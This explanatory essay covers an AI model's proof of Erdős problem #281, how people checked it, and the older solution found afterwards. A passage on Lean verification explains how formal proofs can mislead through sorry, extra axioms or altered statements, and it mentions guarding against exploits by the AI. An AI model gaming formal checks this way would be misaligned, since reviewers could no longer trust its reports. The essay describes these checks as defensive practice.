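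It is easy to get the direction of the inequality wrong with Fatou's lemma. In the lemma's usual form, the average of the lower limit of non-negative functions is at most the lower limit of their averages. Applying this to the uncovered share s(x, N) shows only that the lower density of U(a − x) is at most δ on average, which doesn't help because that density could still be 0. *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* reports that Tao at first objected that the suggested shortcut made this mistake. The suggestion turned out to apply the lemma to the covered share, 1 − s(x, N), instead. The covered share is near its lower limit when the uncovered share is near its upper limit, so the lemma then gives a lower bound on the average upper density of U(a − x).

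Tao also described the model's argument as a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle, which turns a question about a set of integers into one about a measure-preserving system. Moreira explains that Furstenberg introduced the principle for a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, which states that every set of positive integers with positive upper density contains arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. The translation is fairly direct for #281 because the problem is about remainders and the profinite integers are built from them. Tao thought that Erdős and Graham would have known Birkhoff's theorem and the maximal inequality but would not have instinctively used them on this sort of problem. The techniques for covering congruences, which they knew well, looked relevant but were not needed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Tao calling the proof "rather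 different" from earlier ones.

### One k for every residue choice

The remaining step is to replace the separate k for each residue choice with one k that works for all of them. In other settings this can be impossible. For example, for each number x from 0 up to but not including 1, the powers xᵏ tend to 0 as k grows. But 0.9999 to the power 1,000 is still about 0.905, and for any k, some x close to 1 has xᵏ above 1/2.

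GPT-5.2 Pro's proof closes this gap with Dini's theorem. If a sequence of continuous functions on a compact space decreases at every point to a continuous limit, then by Dini's theorem it converges uniformly. This means that for every ε > 0, a single k brings the functions within ε of the limit at all points.

The first-k densities satisfy these conditions. The points of the space are the residue choices, and two of them are close if they agree on a long run of initial classes. This space is compact because each modulus has only finitely many classes, so any infinite sequence of residue choices has a subsequence that settles on one class for n₁, then on one for n₂, and so on. The function dₖ is continuous because it depends only on the first k classes, and it never increases as k grows. The averaging argument showed that its limit is 0 for every residue choice, so the limit function is constant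 and therefore continuous. So for every ε > 0 there is a k such that dₖ(a) < ε for every a, which is what Erdős and Graham asked. The powers xᵏ do not meet the conditions, because the interval without its endpoint 1 is not compact. Adding the endpoint makes the interval compact, but the limit is then discontinuous because it jumps from 0 to 1 there.

One can prove Dini's theorem for residue choices with the correct half of DeepSeek's argument. If no single k worked for ε, one could build a residue choice a, class by class, with dₖ(a) ≥ ε for every k, contradicting the fact that dₖ(a) tends to 0. DeepSeek tried to get the contradiction directly from the density of U(a), without first proving that dₖ(a) tends to 0.

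The proof shows that k exists but gives no bound on its size. Compactness arguments often have this limitation. Moreira gives an example from Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that remain when one divides a set into parts. By Schur's theorem, if one colours all the positive integers with r colours, some x, y and x + y have the same colour. A compactness argument then shows that the same is true of the integers from 1 to some N, where N depends only on r. The argument does not show how large N has to be, and Moreira describes estimating the smallest N as a difficult problem.

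In #281, any bound would have to depend on the particular sequence of moduli as well as ε, because some sequences need many more moduli than others to cover most of the integers. If the moduli are the primes starting from 2, the first two leave only a third of the integers uncovered. The primes from 1,009 onward also satisfy Erdős and Graham's condition, but it takes roughly 80,000 of them to bring the uncovered density below one half.

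For a given sequence that satisfies the condition, one can in principle find k by brute force, computing dₖ for every choice of the first k classes, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the largest value is below ε. The theorem guarantees that this search ends, but not how soon, and the number of cases grows quickly. The nine moduli from 2 to 10 already allow 3,628,800 choices of classes. The older theorems that readers later connected to the problem give a shorter proof and reduce the search to one choice of classes for each k.

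## Reporting the proof and checking it

Somani reported the proof in the comment thread for #281 on the Erdős problems site. He linked to the whole chat, briefly summarized the argument and asked other members to verify it. He said a gap was most likely in the step from a set of positive measure in the profinite integers to a shift whose uncovered set has positive upper density.

### Naming the weakest step

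This was the right step to name because the end of the proof is a standard compactness argument, which DeepSeek also got right, and DeepSeek's proof failed at the step where GPT-5.2 Pro's introduced the shifts. A checker who starts there can see whether the proof produces a single shift that leaves enough integers uncovered for arbitrarily large N. If it produces only a different shift for each N, the proof has a gap, and the checker can report it without reading the rest.

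That saves time for the few people able to judge such proofs. In a post later in 2026, Tao described a growing mismatch between how fast people can generate, verify and digest proofs. After the release of GPT-5.5 and the publicity around problem #1196, nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions were awaiting assessment on the AI contributions wiki, a backlog he called unprecedented. Somani posted in January, before that backlog formed.

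The link to the chat matters as much as the summary, because someone who summarises a proof they only partly follow may fix or omit a faulty line without noticing. A checker needs the model's own text to see whether this happened. If the poster names a weak step, a checker who trusts that choice may skim the others.

Posters can do some of the checking themselves, even without knowing any ergodic theory. For #281, they can look for where the proof uses Erdős and Graham's condition. Because of the powers-of-10 example, a valid proof has to apply the condition to some residue choice other than the one it started with. DeepSeek's proof applies it only to the original choice, so a reader can tell that the argument is invalid without finding the faulty line.

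A test like this can expose a wrong proof, but passing it is weak evidence that a proof is right. Newcomers usually don't know what conditions a cited theorem needs. For example, Birkhoff's theorem requires a genuine measure, but a proof that wrongly applied it to the density of ordinary integers might look just as convincing to them.

### Tao's check

Somani announced the proof on X early on 18 January (UTC). Tao had already read it by then, since Blockchain.News cites the announcement as its source for Tao's verdict. If the time stamp in the chat's web address is right, the announcement came about 26 hours after the chat began, and the run, the forum post and Tao's first assessment all took place in between.

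Tao also translated the argument from ergodic theory into combinatorial language and went through the derivations again, according to *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*. He concluded that the proof was correct.

Rewriting a proof is a stricter test than reading it. A combinatorial version of this argument can replace a random profinite integer with a random remainder modulo the least common multiple of the moduli in use, so that measures become counts. The writer then has to say how many classes to take before choosing N, and which of these numbers may depend on the shift. A reader can miss those choices when a proof cites a theorem such as Birkhoff's, but someone who writes them out will notice if they come in the wrong order.

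In the thread, Tao wrote that the method impressed him less than the absence of mistakes in exchanging limits or quantifiers. He thought earlier language models would almost certainly have made such mistakes. DeepSeek's attempt did contain this kind of mistake, which suggests that other models of the time were also at risk of making it.

Tao then put the result in Section 1 of the AI contributions wiki, which covers previously open problems, and called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far. The Decoder and others repeated the phrase. In context, "unambiguous" describes how well the result fitted that section, not how deep or difficult the proof was.

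Tao's remark changed as it spread. *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* quotes him as calling the proof "the clearest first-of-its-kind result". This leaves out his "perhaps", and "first-of-its-kind" seems to have come from "Section 1", which is the name of a category on a wiki and doesn't mean that the proof was the first of its kind.

An expert can also judge how hard a problem was, which neither a proof checker nor a layperson can do reliably. Tao thought #281 was well within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist, though translating the problem into ergodic theory would take some thought. The people who had looked at it seemed to him to be mainly experts in probabilistic combinatorics and covering congruences, which turned out not to be quite the right background.

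Sometimes an expert has to work out what the model meant before checking the proof. GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to #1196 also came from a single prompt, but Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the raw output was poor and that an expert had to sift through it. Such cases make it harder to tell what the check established, because the expert may have supplied part of the argument while interpreting the output.

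Tao mistakenly objected to the shortcut through Fatou's lemma, although he had just taught graduate measure theory and had often seen the error he suspected. The shortcut was an optional simplification, so his objection did not cast doubt on the original proof. The exchange shows the value of checking in a public thread, where other people can correct the checker.

### Second opinions from other models

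Google's Gemini 3 Pro also judged the proof correct. This adds little evidence, because language models can approve wrong proofs too, as Claude Opus did with one from DeepSeek.

How strongly a model's approval supports a proof depends on how often the model also approves wrong proofs. As an invented example, suppose a model approves 95% of correct proofs and 60% of wrong ones, and half the proofs it sees are correct. Its approval then raises the chance that a proof is correct from 50% to only about 61%. Asking the same model again may not help much, because it can overlook the same error each time.

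Anyone who wants to use a model to check proofs can first test whether it finds the fault in DeepSeek's proof, or in a copy of GPT-5.2 Pro's proof with one step deliberately broken. It is better to ask the model for the first unjustified step than to ask it to confirm that the proof is correct, which invites agreement.

A model's specific objection to a proof is usually more useful than its approval, because a person can check the step in question. For example, when GPT-5.2 Pro reviewed the finished proof and suggested Fatou's lemma, it objected to the same passage that Somani had named, and people on the forum could settle the point without trusting the model.

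### The Lean version

A member of the forum used Aristotle and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to formalise the proof in Lean. The member said which lines of the file contained the statement and the theorem, and asked experienced Lean users to check them. It is unclear whether anybody did. The date of the formalisation is also uncertain. One commenter in the public discussion after the announcement described the proof as unformalised, so the Lean version may have come some days after Tao's check.

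Aristotle can use an informal English proof as a guide. An employee of Harmonic said that if the English proof is correct, the system has a good chance of translating it into Lean. A failed translation is therefore only weak evidence that the proof is wrong, since Aristotle may just have gotten stuck.

Once a file is complete, a small program called the kernel checks every inference in it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms, and no step depends on how carefully or charitably someone reads it. The likely errors in an argument like this one are subtle mistakes about limits, so the kernel's acceptance is a much stronger guarantee than any number of approvals from language models.

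However, the guarantee covers only the formal theorem, not GPT-5.2 Pro's English proof. An AI system may fill a gap while formalising a proof, or take a different route to the same conclusion. A successful check would therefore show that the answer to #281 is yes even if the English proof were flawed. Somebody has to read the English proof, as Tao did, to learn whether it is sound.

A Lean file can also mislead readers about the theorem itself, most crudely by leaving out part of the proof. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will issue a warning but still process the rest of the file. An author can also declare an extra axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. If that axiom is the hard step, the formal proof doesn't establish the theorem.

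Both are easy to detect. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists everything the proof assumes. An ordinary proof in Lean's mathematical library uses at most three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any other name in the list needs an explanation, and `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing.

The command does not list assumptions written into the theorem's statement. Including such assumptions can be honest. For example, a formal proof from August 2026 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186 openly assumed certain numerical bounds and exponential-sum estimates. But a reader who hears only that "Lean checked it" will not know about such assumptions.

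More elaborate tricks are possible because a Lean file can contain programs that change how Lean processes the rest of the file. Lean's own leaderboard for AI formalisation therefore accepts a solution only if it passes a separate tool called the comparator. This tool compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel again. It cannot check whether the trusted copy expresses what the mathematician meant.

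People still make that last judgement, and careful projects assign someone to do it. When Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise a disproof of problem #367, he wrote the final statement by hand to guard against exploits by the AI, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. Epoch AI used an automated pipeline to formalise 17 problems for its Erdős benchmark, and Bloom then checked each statement against the original question.

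Even a faithful statement may be less interesting than expected. In November 2025 Aristotle proved problem #124 in Lean. Bloom confirmed that the formal proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in at least one source. But Erdős had also asked a harder version, which remained open.

### Testing the formal statement of #281

The forum member pointed to the lines containing the statement, which left much less to review. The kernel checks the proof, so a reviewer can read only the theorem and the definitions it uses. For #281, the theorem should be the implication that Erdős and Graham asked about, with every quantifier in its original place.

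If a mistake in this statement makes the theorem false, the formalisation will normally fail because no valid proof exists. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous because it can pass every automatic check.

| Slip in the formal statement | What the theorem then claims | Can a valid proof exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition and conclusion both refer to the same single residue choice | If U(a) has density 0, then dₖ(a) tends to 0; the powers of 10 are a counterexample | No |
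| k comes after the residue choice: "for every a there is a k" | Each residue choice has its own k, so the last step of the proof is unnecessary | Yes |
| The density of U(a) is defined as the limit of the first-k densities | The condition already contains what the averaging argument has to prove | Yes |
| ε is a whole number | The first class alone is always enough, because it leaves a density below 1 | Yes |
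| Shares are computed by whole-number division | Any set that misses a positive integer has density 0, so the first class is again enough | Yes |

The slip about the density of U(a) would be especially hard to spot, because it moves DeepSeek's error into a definition. Lean would accept the definition, since an author may define a word in any consistent way. The last slip is common among beginners. In Lean, dividing the natural number 3 by the natural number 4 gives 0, so the author has to convert the counts to real or rational numbers before dividing.

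A reviewer can catch several of these slips by trying the definitions on examples with known answers. For the classes 0 (mod 2) and 1 (mod 4), the density of the uncovered integers should be 1/4, but a definition that uses whole-number division would give 0. The primes should satisfy Erdős and Graham's condition and the powers of 10 should not, so a definition that accepts both sequences, or neither, is wrong. For the powers of 3, the residue choice that covers every integer should leave an uncovered set of density 0, but defining density through the first k classes would give at least 1/2. Ideally the file includes these examples as small theorems, so that Lean checks them too.

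None of the examples tests the order of the quantifiers in the conclusion, so the reviewer has to read that line and check that "there is a k" comes before "for every a".

In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input, so an author may define the density of a set as 0 when the limit does not exist. Sets without a density do occur in this problem, as Besicovitch's example shows. With this definition, the condition would allow sequences for which some uncovered sets have no density, so the theorem would claim more than Erdős and Graham asked.

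That stronger theorem is true. The version of the proof that uses Birkhoff's theorem still works, because the uncovered sets it produces have a positive density, but the version that uses Fatou's lemma would no longer be enough, because the set it produces might have no density. An author can avoid the question by writing the condition as a limit: the share of uncovered integers up to N tends to 0 as N grows.

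Other differences in wording are harmless, such as numbering the moduli from 0 instead of 1. Allowing the same modulus to appear twice is also harmless, because the proof never uses the fact that the moduli are different.

### Correctness and novelty

A correct proof of a theorem published decades ago would pass all of these checks, whether by the poster, a second model, an expert or Lean. Tao's check gave good grounds for calling the proof correct. Putting it in Section 1 also required that nobody had answered the question before, and the only way to find that out was to search the literature.

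## The earlier solution found after the announcement

Somani said in his announcement on X that no prior solutions had been found, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI repeated this on 18 January 2026. Within hours, Blockchain.News made the stronger claim that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved #281 "without any prior human solutions". This claim was stronger because a search can miss an existing solution, as this one had.

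KoishiChan, a user of the Erdős problems site, pointed out in the comment thread that #281 follows from two known theorems. One is Rogers' theorem, which appears in *Sequences*, a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth. The other is about the multiples of an infinite sequence of integers, and Tao traced it through the references to a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős himself. Tao then moved the result from Section 1 to Section 2 of the AI contributions wiki. All this had happened by 19 January, when he published a blog post about Rogers' theorem.

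The 1936 paper contains only half of the solution, but some readers then overcorrected and wrote that Erdős had published all of it 90 years earlier. Both theorems predate 1980, when Erdős and Graham posed the question, so neither source could have mentioned it.

News reports handled the correction unevenly. The Blockchain.News page kept its original claim. Hüseynzadə (2026), in *Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem*, still called #281 an open problem on the afternoon of 19 January. The Decoder acknowledged that earlier proofs existed and might have influenced the model, but it also repeated Tao's first verdict, given before the older theorems came to light. *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* describes KoishiChan's find in detail, but its title does not mention it. The article also says the problem sat unresolved in the database for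 45 years, although Bloom only started his list in 2023. It is unclear whether Somani or Brockman posted a correction.

### The older proof

Write 0 for the residue choice that takes the class of 0 for every modulus. Its uncovered set U(0) consists of the integers that none of the moduli divides. By Rogers' theorem, no other choice leaves a larger density uncovered after finitely many moduli:

dₖ(a) ≤ dₖ(0) for every a and every k.

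The Davenport–Erdős theorem deals with the choice 0. The lower density of a set is the smallest limiting share of the integers up to N that it contains, just as the upper density is the largest. Davenport and Erdős proved that the lower density of the multiples of n₁, n₂, n₃, … is the limit of the densities of the multiples of the first k terms. For the integers left over, this means that

the upper density of U(0) = the limit of dₖ(0) as k grows.

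Now assume, as Erdős and Graham did, that every residue choice leaves an uncovered set of density 0. Then U(0) has density 0, so dₖ(0) tends to 0. For any ε > 0, pick a k with dₖ(0) < ε. By Rogers' theorem, dₖ(a) < ε for every other residue choice a, so the answer to #281 is yes.

Each theorem handles one of the two steps that make the problem hard. The Davenport–Erdős theorem justifies passing from the whole uncovered set to the first-k densities, the step that DeepSeek got wrong. Rogers' theorem makes one k work for every residue choice, so the proof doesn't need a compactness argument.

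### Why the class of 0 is safe

In the powers-of-10 example, a choice of residues covers all the positive integers even though its first-k densities stay high. The Davenport–Erdős theorem rules this out when every residue is 0, but the multiples of a sequence can still behave strangely.

Besicovitch's 1934 example has moduli in blocks, each containing all the integers from T + 1 to 2T for some large T. Choosing T suitably makes the density of the block's multiples as small as needed, but the block itself contains half of the integers up to 2T. If the blocks are far enough apart, the densities of their multiples can add up to less than 1/10, so dₖ(0) always stays above 9/10. Yet the uncovered share of the integers up to N drops to 1/2 or less each time N reaches the end of a block. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, it also returns to about 9/10 or more infinitely often. U(0) therefore has no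 density, and in particular it does not have density 0.

The part of the theorem that #281 needs has a short proof. It starts with a random positive integer m, chosen with probability proportional to 1/mˢ, where s is slightly above 1. Since 1/mˢ is a product with one factor for each prime power in m, the exponents of different primes are independent. The prime power pʲ divides m with probability 1/pʲˢ. As s falls towards 1, this probability rises towards 1/pʲ, which is the density of the multiples of pʲ.

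Raising the exponents in m can only make it divisible by more of the moduli. So as s falls towards 1, the probability that m avoids the first k moduli decreases to the limit dₖ(0). That probability is therefore at least dₖ(0) for every s above 1.

Suppose that dₖ(0) never falls below some positive number c. These probabilities are countably additive, so m avoids all the moduli with probability at least c, whatever the value of s. But if U(0) had density 0, the probability that m is in U(0) would tend to 0 as s approached 1, because the probability that m falls in any fixed range of small numbers would also tend to 0. So U(0) can have density 0 only if dₖ(0) tends to 0.

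This argument works only for the class of 0. A multiple of 10 stays a multiple of 10 when it is multiplied by primes, but multiplying by primes can move an integer in and out of the class of 1 (mod 10). For example, 3 is outside that class, 3 × 7 = 21 is in it, and 3 × 7 × 3 = 63 is outside again.

### Why no other choice leaves more

The moduli 4 and 6 illustrate Rogers' theorem. The pattern of covered integers repeats every 12, so we only need to check the remainders from 0 to 11. The classes 0 (mod 4) and 0 (mod 6) cover 0, 4, 6 and 8, which leaves 8/12 of the integers uncovered. Replacing 0 (mod 6) with 1 (mod 6) covers 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8, which leaves 7/12 uncovered. Of the 24 possible residue choices, half leave 8/12 and half leave 7/12.

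The difference comes from overlap. Two classes with these moduli either have no integer in common or share exactly one remainder modulo 12. The classes of 0 share the remainder 0, so they overlap as much as two classes can. With three or more moduli, counting pairwise overlaps is not enough, because some integers may lie in three classes at once.

Tao's blog post of 19 January contains a proof of the general theorem. It prompted Kucheriaviy (2026), in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*, to study the same question in other number systems. One of the arguments in that paper, applied to the ordinary integers, gives a proof that one can follow on a grid. For the moduli 4 and 6, arrange the remainders modulo 12 by their remainders modulo 4 and modulo 3:

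| | 0 (mod 4) | 1 (mod 4) | 2 (mod 4) | 3 (mod 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mod 3) | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 (mod 3) | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 (mod 3) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 11 |

The class 0 (mod 4) fills the first column. The class 1 (mod 6) consists of 1 and 7 in the middle row, so together the two classes cover three of the four numbers in that row. If the second class slides sideways until it meets the first column, it consists of 4 and 10, and the two classes cover only two numbers in the row. If it then slides up to the top row, it becomes the class 0 (mod 6), consisting of 0 and 6, and the two classes still cover four numbers in total.

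Sliding never increases the number of covered integers. Each class that intersects a row appears there as a class modulo 1, 2 or 4. Once these classes all contain 0, they are nested, because every multiple of 4 is a multiple of 2, so together they cover only what the largest one covers. In any other position they cover at least as many integers. The same argument applies to columns, with classes modulo 1 or 3.

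For a general list of moduli, the grid has one direction for each prime that divides their least common multiple. Sliding the classes in each direction in turn makes every class contain 0 without increasing the covered share. Tao noted that the method of compressions, a standard technique in combinatorics for moving sets step by step into a simpler position, also proves the theorem.

There are 3,628,800 ways to choose one residue for each modulus from 2 to 10. By Rogers' theorem, choosing 0 for every modulus leaves the largest density of integers uncovered, so the other choices don't need to be checked to find that maximum. The uncovered integers are those not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, which have density 8/35. The theorem doesn't limit how small the uncovered density can be, and with some moduli, such as 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, another choice covers every integer.

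### How the two proofs compare

The older proof establishes a stronger theorem because it needs Erdős and Graham's condition only for the residue choice that gives U(0). If U(0) has density 0, so does every other uncovered set. This implication does not hold for every residue choice. In the powers-of-10 example, one choice covers every positive integer, but that does not imply that the other uncovered sets have density 0.

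GPT-5.2 Pro's proof requires the condition to hold for more than one choice of classes, because it applies the condition to randomly shifted classes. Even if the proof starts with the class of 0 for every modulus, the shifts usually produce other classes.

The older proof also makes it practical to find k. For the moduli 2, 3, 4, 5, … and a tolerance of one fifth, it is enough to track dₖ(0), which falls each time the sequence reaches a new prime. It first drops below one fifth at 13, just as it does when the moduli are only the primes. The twelve moduli from 2 to 13 are therefore enough for any choice of residues, but the first eleven are not.

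The model's proof uses very little about the integers, so it still works in some settings where the older one fails. For example, suppose one picks two different classes for each modulus instead of one. Shifting a pair of different classes gives another such pair, and each modulus still has only finitely many pairs, so both halves of the model's proof still work. The older proof has no obvious counterpart, because the two classes cannot both be 0 and Rogers' theorem does not identify the pairs that leave the most uncovered.

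The grid of points (x, y) with x and y whole numbers is another such setting. The points with x even, those with y even and those with x + y even together cover the whole grid, because x + y is even whenever x and y are both odd. Replacing "y even" with "y odd" leaves a quarter of the grid uncovered, namely the points with x odd and y even. So the sets that contain (0, 0) leave the least uncovered here, whereas by Rogers' theorem the classes that contain 0 always leave the most.

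One can extend these three sets to an infinite list by adding others so sparse that together they cover very little of the grid. The choice through (0, 0) then covers the whole grid, while another choice leaves nearly a quarter of it uncovered, however many of the sets are used. The stronger theorem is therefore false on the grid. The direct analogue of the statement Erdős and Graham asked about is still true, and the model's argument proves it if one measures shares of the grid in larger and larger squares.

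Tao saw some conceptual overlap between the earlier solution and GPT-5.2 Pro's but considered them different proofs, according to *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*.

### Rogers' theorem in other number systems

The three sets on the grid are the smallest case of a counterexample in Kucheriaviy's paper. The sliding proof fails for them because none of the three contains another, whereas with the multiples of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each set contains the next. A counterexample needs at least three sets because the overlap argument for 4 and 6 works for any two.

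Kucheriaviy then determined which number systems have a version of Rogers' theorem. Kucheriaviy replaced the multiples of a modulus with ideals, which are sets closed under addition and under multiplication by any number in the system. An order, a system of certain whole-number-like elements of a larger number field, satisfies the theorem exactly when it is a Dedekind domain. In a Dedekind domain, every nonzero ideal factors uniquely into prime ideals, much as every positive integer factors into primes. The Gaussian integers a + bi, where a and b are ordinary integers and i is the square root of −1, are one example.

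If one keeps only the numbers a + 2bi, unique factorisation and Rogers' theorem both fail. Kucheriaviy's example uses three ideals, generated by 2, by 2i, and by 2 + 2i together with 4. Together they contain every number of the form 2x + 2yi, which is half the system. The first ideal contains those with y even, the second those with x even, and the third those with x + y even, as on the grid. Adding 2 to every member of the second ideal reduces the covered share from 1/2 to 3/8.

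Kucheriaviy proved a similar result for finite commutative rings, such as the remainders modulo 12. The theorem holds for such a ring exactly when the ring splits into parts whose ideals form chains. For the remainders modulo 12, these parts are the remainders modulo 4 and modulo 3, which are the columns and rows of the grid above.

This work followed indirectly from Somani's prompt. The model's proof led people to look at #281 again, KoishiChan's comment brought Rogers' theorem to Tao's attention, and Kucheriaviy took up the question from Tao's blog post. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof does not use Rogers' theorem.

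### Why nobody had made the connection

Halberstam and Roth gave Rogers' theorem three pages in *Sequences*. They wrote in a footnote that Rogers had communicated the unpublished result to them, and he never published it separately. In his blog post, Tao could list only three later papers that cited it, from 1996, 2007 and 2008, and as far as he could tell the result was not available online. He thought this might explain why AI tools did not know it either.

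Filaseta, Ford and three other experts were also unaware of the theorem when they wrote their 2007 paper on covering systems. They added a mention of it only after the French number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum told them about it. Tao had not known the theorem before KoishiChan's comment.

The theorem was a little less hidden than this suggests. Kucheriaviy points out that R. J. Simpson independently proved an equivalent result in 1986, as a lemma in a journal article about exact coverings of the integers, in which every integer lies in exactly one class. A search for Rogers' name would not have found it, and somebody interested in #281 would have had little reason to read an article on exact coverings.

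It is harder to explain why Erdős missed the connection. He had written the 1936 paper with Davenport, and Halberstam and Roth used Rogers' theorem mainly to simplify the proof of another of his results. He also knew their book and later recommended it to readers as excellent, but he may not have remembered those three pages in 1980.

Tao emailed Tenenbaum about this. Tenenbaum had posed questions jointly with Erdős and had revisited a group of Erdős's problems in *Some of Erdős' unconventional problems in number theory, thirty-four years later* (2013). Tenenbaum agreed that the two theorems settle #281 immediately, and speculated that somebody had altered the wording of the problem.

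No other version of the problem is known, but at least one natural variant would have been no harder. In some related questions, Erdős let each class remove only the integers at least as large as its modulus. The class of 0 contains no positive integers smaller than its modulus, so this restriction does not change U(0), and the older proof still works.

Tao thought the more likely explanation was that Rogers' theorem was not as widely known as it deserved to be. He replied that it was "not inconceivable" that even Erdős failed to recall it while preparing a long paper of open questions with Graham. This seems plausible, because the Davenport–Erdős theorem is about multiples and #281 is about arbitrary residues. Without Rogers' theorem, there is no obvious reason to expect the first to settle the second. Tao hoped the discussion would make more sieve theorists aware of Rogers' theorem.

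### How to search for an earlier solution

A search for the wording of #281 was unlikely to find either theorem. Searching for intermediate statements that would solve the problem if true would have been more useful, and small calculations can suggest them. Calculating the uncovered densities for a few short lists of moduli, such as 4 and 6, shows that the density is always largest when every residue class is 0. A search for an existing proof of this pattern leads to Rogers.

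The same fact can appear under different names in several branches of mathematics. Halberstam and Roth wrote about congruence classes, Simpson about exact coverings, Kucheriaviy about cosets of ideals, and Davenport and Erdős about sets of multiples. A search for only "covering congruences", the term in Erdős and Graham's chapter, would have missed much of this work.

Citations can lead to sources that a text search cannot find. The 2007 paper by Filaseta and colleagues, a prominent work on covering systems, mentions Rogers' theorem. A reader who checked which older results the paper relied on could have found the reference to *Sequences* and then gone to a library. A language model with web search could have found the book's title the same way, even if the relevant pages were not online.

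Asking people who know the older literature also helps, as the 2007 authors' exchange with Tenenbaum shows. Posting a new proof helps people find an old one too, because readers who know that the answer is yes can look for the shortest route to it.

### What a failed search allows one to claim

A failed literature search is weaker evidence that a problem was unsolved when overlooked solutions are common. Of the 13 problems that Feng and colleagues' AI system answered meaningfully, nine already had a solution in the literature. A hypothetical search that found two-thirds of those solutions would miss three. It would also find nothing for the other four problems, so three of the seven problems with no search result, or about 43%, would have an earlier solution. If the search found eight of the nine, this share would fall to one in five.

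These figures are only a rough guide because they cover only 13 problems. But they concern problems that, like #281, were listed as open when an AI system solved them. Later in 2026, Scientific American reported that many AI solutions of Erdős problems were less original than they first appeared.

Even when a search finds no published proof of the exact statement, the result may follow in a few lines from known theorems. For #281, a search could have established at most that nobody had written the answer down. To find out whether it followed from older work, somebody had to recognise that two separate results fit together. The AI contributions wiki puts both published proofs and short deductions from known theorems in Section 2, so the section number alone does not show which kind of earlier solution an entry has.

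Somani could have announced that the Erdős problems site listed #281 as open on 17 January 2026, said where he had searched and for which statements, and reported that he had found no earlier solution in those searches. All of that would still have been true after KoishiChan's comment.

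## What the model did and what people did

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the proof of #281, but people did most of the work before and after it.

| Task | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the problem | Erdős and Graham posed it, and Bloom put it on his site | None |
| Choosing it | Somani | None known |
| Prompting | Somani, apparently by pasting in the problem | None known |
| Finding the proof | Nobody, as far as the shared chat shows | GPT-5.2 Pro |
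| Summarising it | Somani, for the comment thread | Unknown |
| Checking it | Tao | Gemini 3 Pro, and later GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Searching the literature | KoishiChan and Tao | Unknown |
| Formalising it | A forum member, who ran the tools and asked Lean users to check the statement | Aristotle and Gemini 3.0 Flash |

Erdős and Graham supplied a precise question (first row), and the answer they hoped for was correct, so the model didn't have to work out which statement was worth proving.

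The literature search may also have involved AI. Feng and colleagues describe KoishiChan's correction of the claim about #333 as their team's response, and say the team already knew of the older solution from its AI system, Aletheia. It is unclear how KoishiChan found Rogers' theorem.

Saying that GPT-5.2 Pro solved #281 "on its own" can mean that nobody steered it, that it didn't retrieve an existing proof, or that it had a new idea, and the evidence is different for each.

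### Steering

There is good evidence that nobody steered the model. The shared chat reportedly contains one prompt and no follow-up. Even if Somani had learned something from earlier chats, he could not have passed it on in a prompt containing only the text of the problem, though he could have done so through account settings such as saved instructions.

Somani did choose which model to use, and that choice affected whether a proof appeared at all, but it added no mathematics to the proof. Another system, Aletheia, had worked through every problem on the site's open list in early December 2025, when #281 was still on it, and #281 is not among the 13 problems it answered meaningfully.

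### The training data

GPT-5.2 Pro did not reproduce the older solution. Even Feng and colleagues, who are generally wary of claims of novelty, note that the two solutions are distinct. Tao's remark that Rogers' theorem was apparently not available online is weaker evidence, because a company can train a model on scanned books.

It is much harder to rule out that the model had seen a similar argument elsewhere. A paper or lecture notes on ergodic theory could prove a general statement that includes #281 as a special case, without mentioning Erdős or covering congruences. Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data, and even if they could, a text search might miss the same argument in different notation.

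A model may reproduce something from its training without attribution, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism." Their clearest example is #1089, which asks how many points in a high-dimensional space guarantee a given number of different distances. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper already contained the answer. Aletheia's reasoning log doesn't show it opening that paper, so by their definition the solution was an independent rediscovery. But Aletheia repeatedly mentioned the paper's sequel in the log, and they think it very likely that the model had learned the result in training. A log that shows no copying is therefore only moderate evidence of originality.

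Somani's earlier problem, #397, is another reason for caution. Aletheia and GPT-5.2 Pro separately produced the same formula for an infinite family of solutions. It later emerged that essentially the same question had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. The two systems, which come from rival companies, may have agreed because both had trained on a published solution, or because the formula is simply the easiest one to find.

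Nobody seems to have found a comparable source for #281. That makes it less likely that the model retrieved a complete proof, but does not rule it out.

### How new the idea was

The proof uses standard theorems that a graduate student in ergodic theory would know. The new part was treating #281 as a question about random shifts of the profinite integers.

Tao thought that a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist could have solved the problem, but that earlier readers had used the wrong methods. He suggested that this may have led Erdős and Graham to overestimate its difficulty. He judged this after reading a solution, when most problems look easier, but the proof's short length is consistent with his view.

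On this account, the model's advantage was breadth. The later solution to #1196 followed a similar pattern. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on that problem began with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

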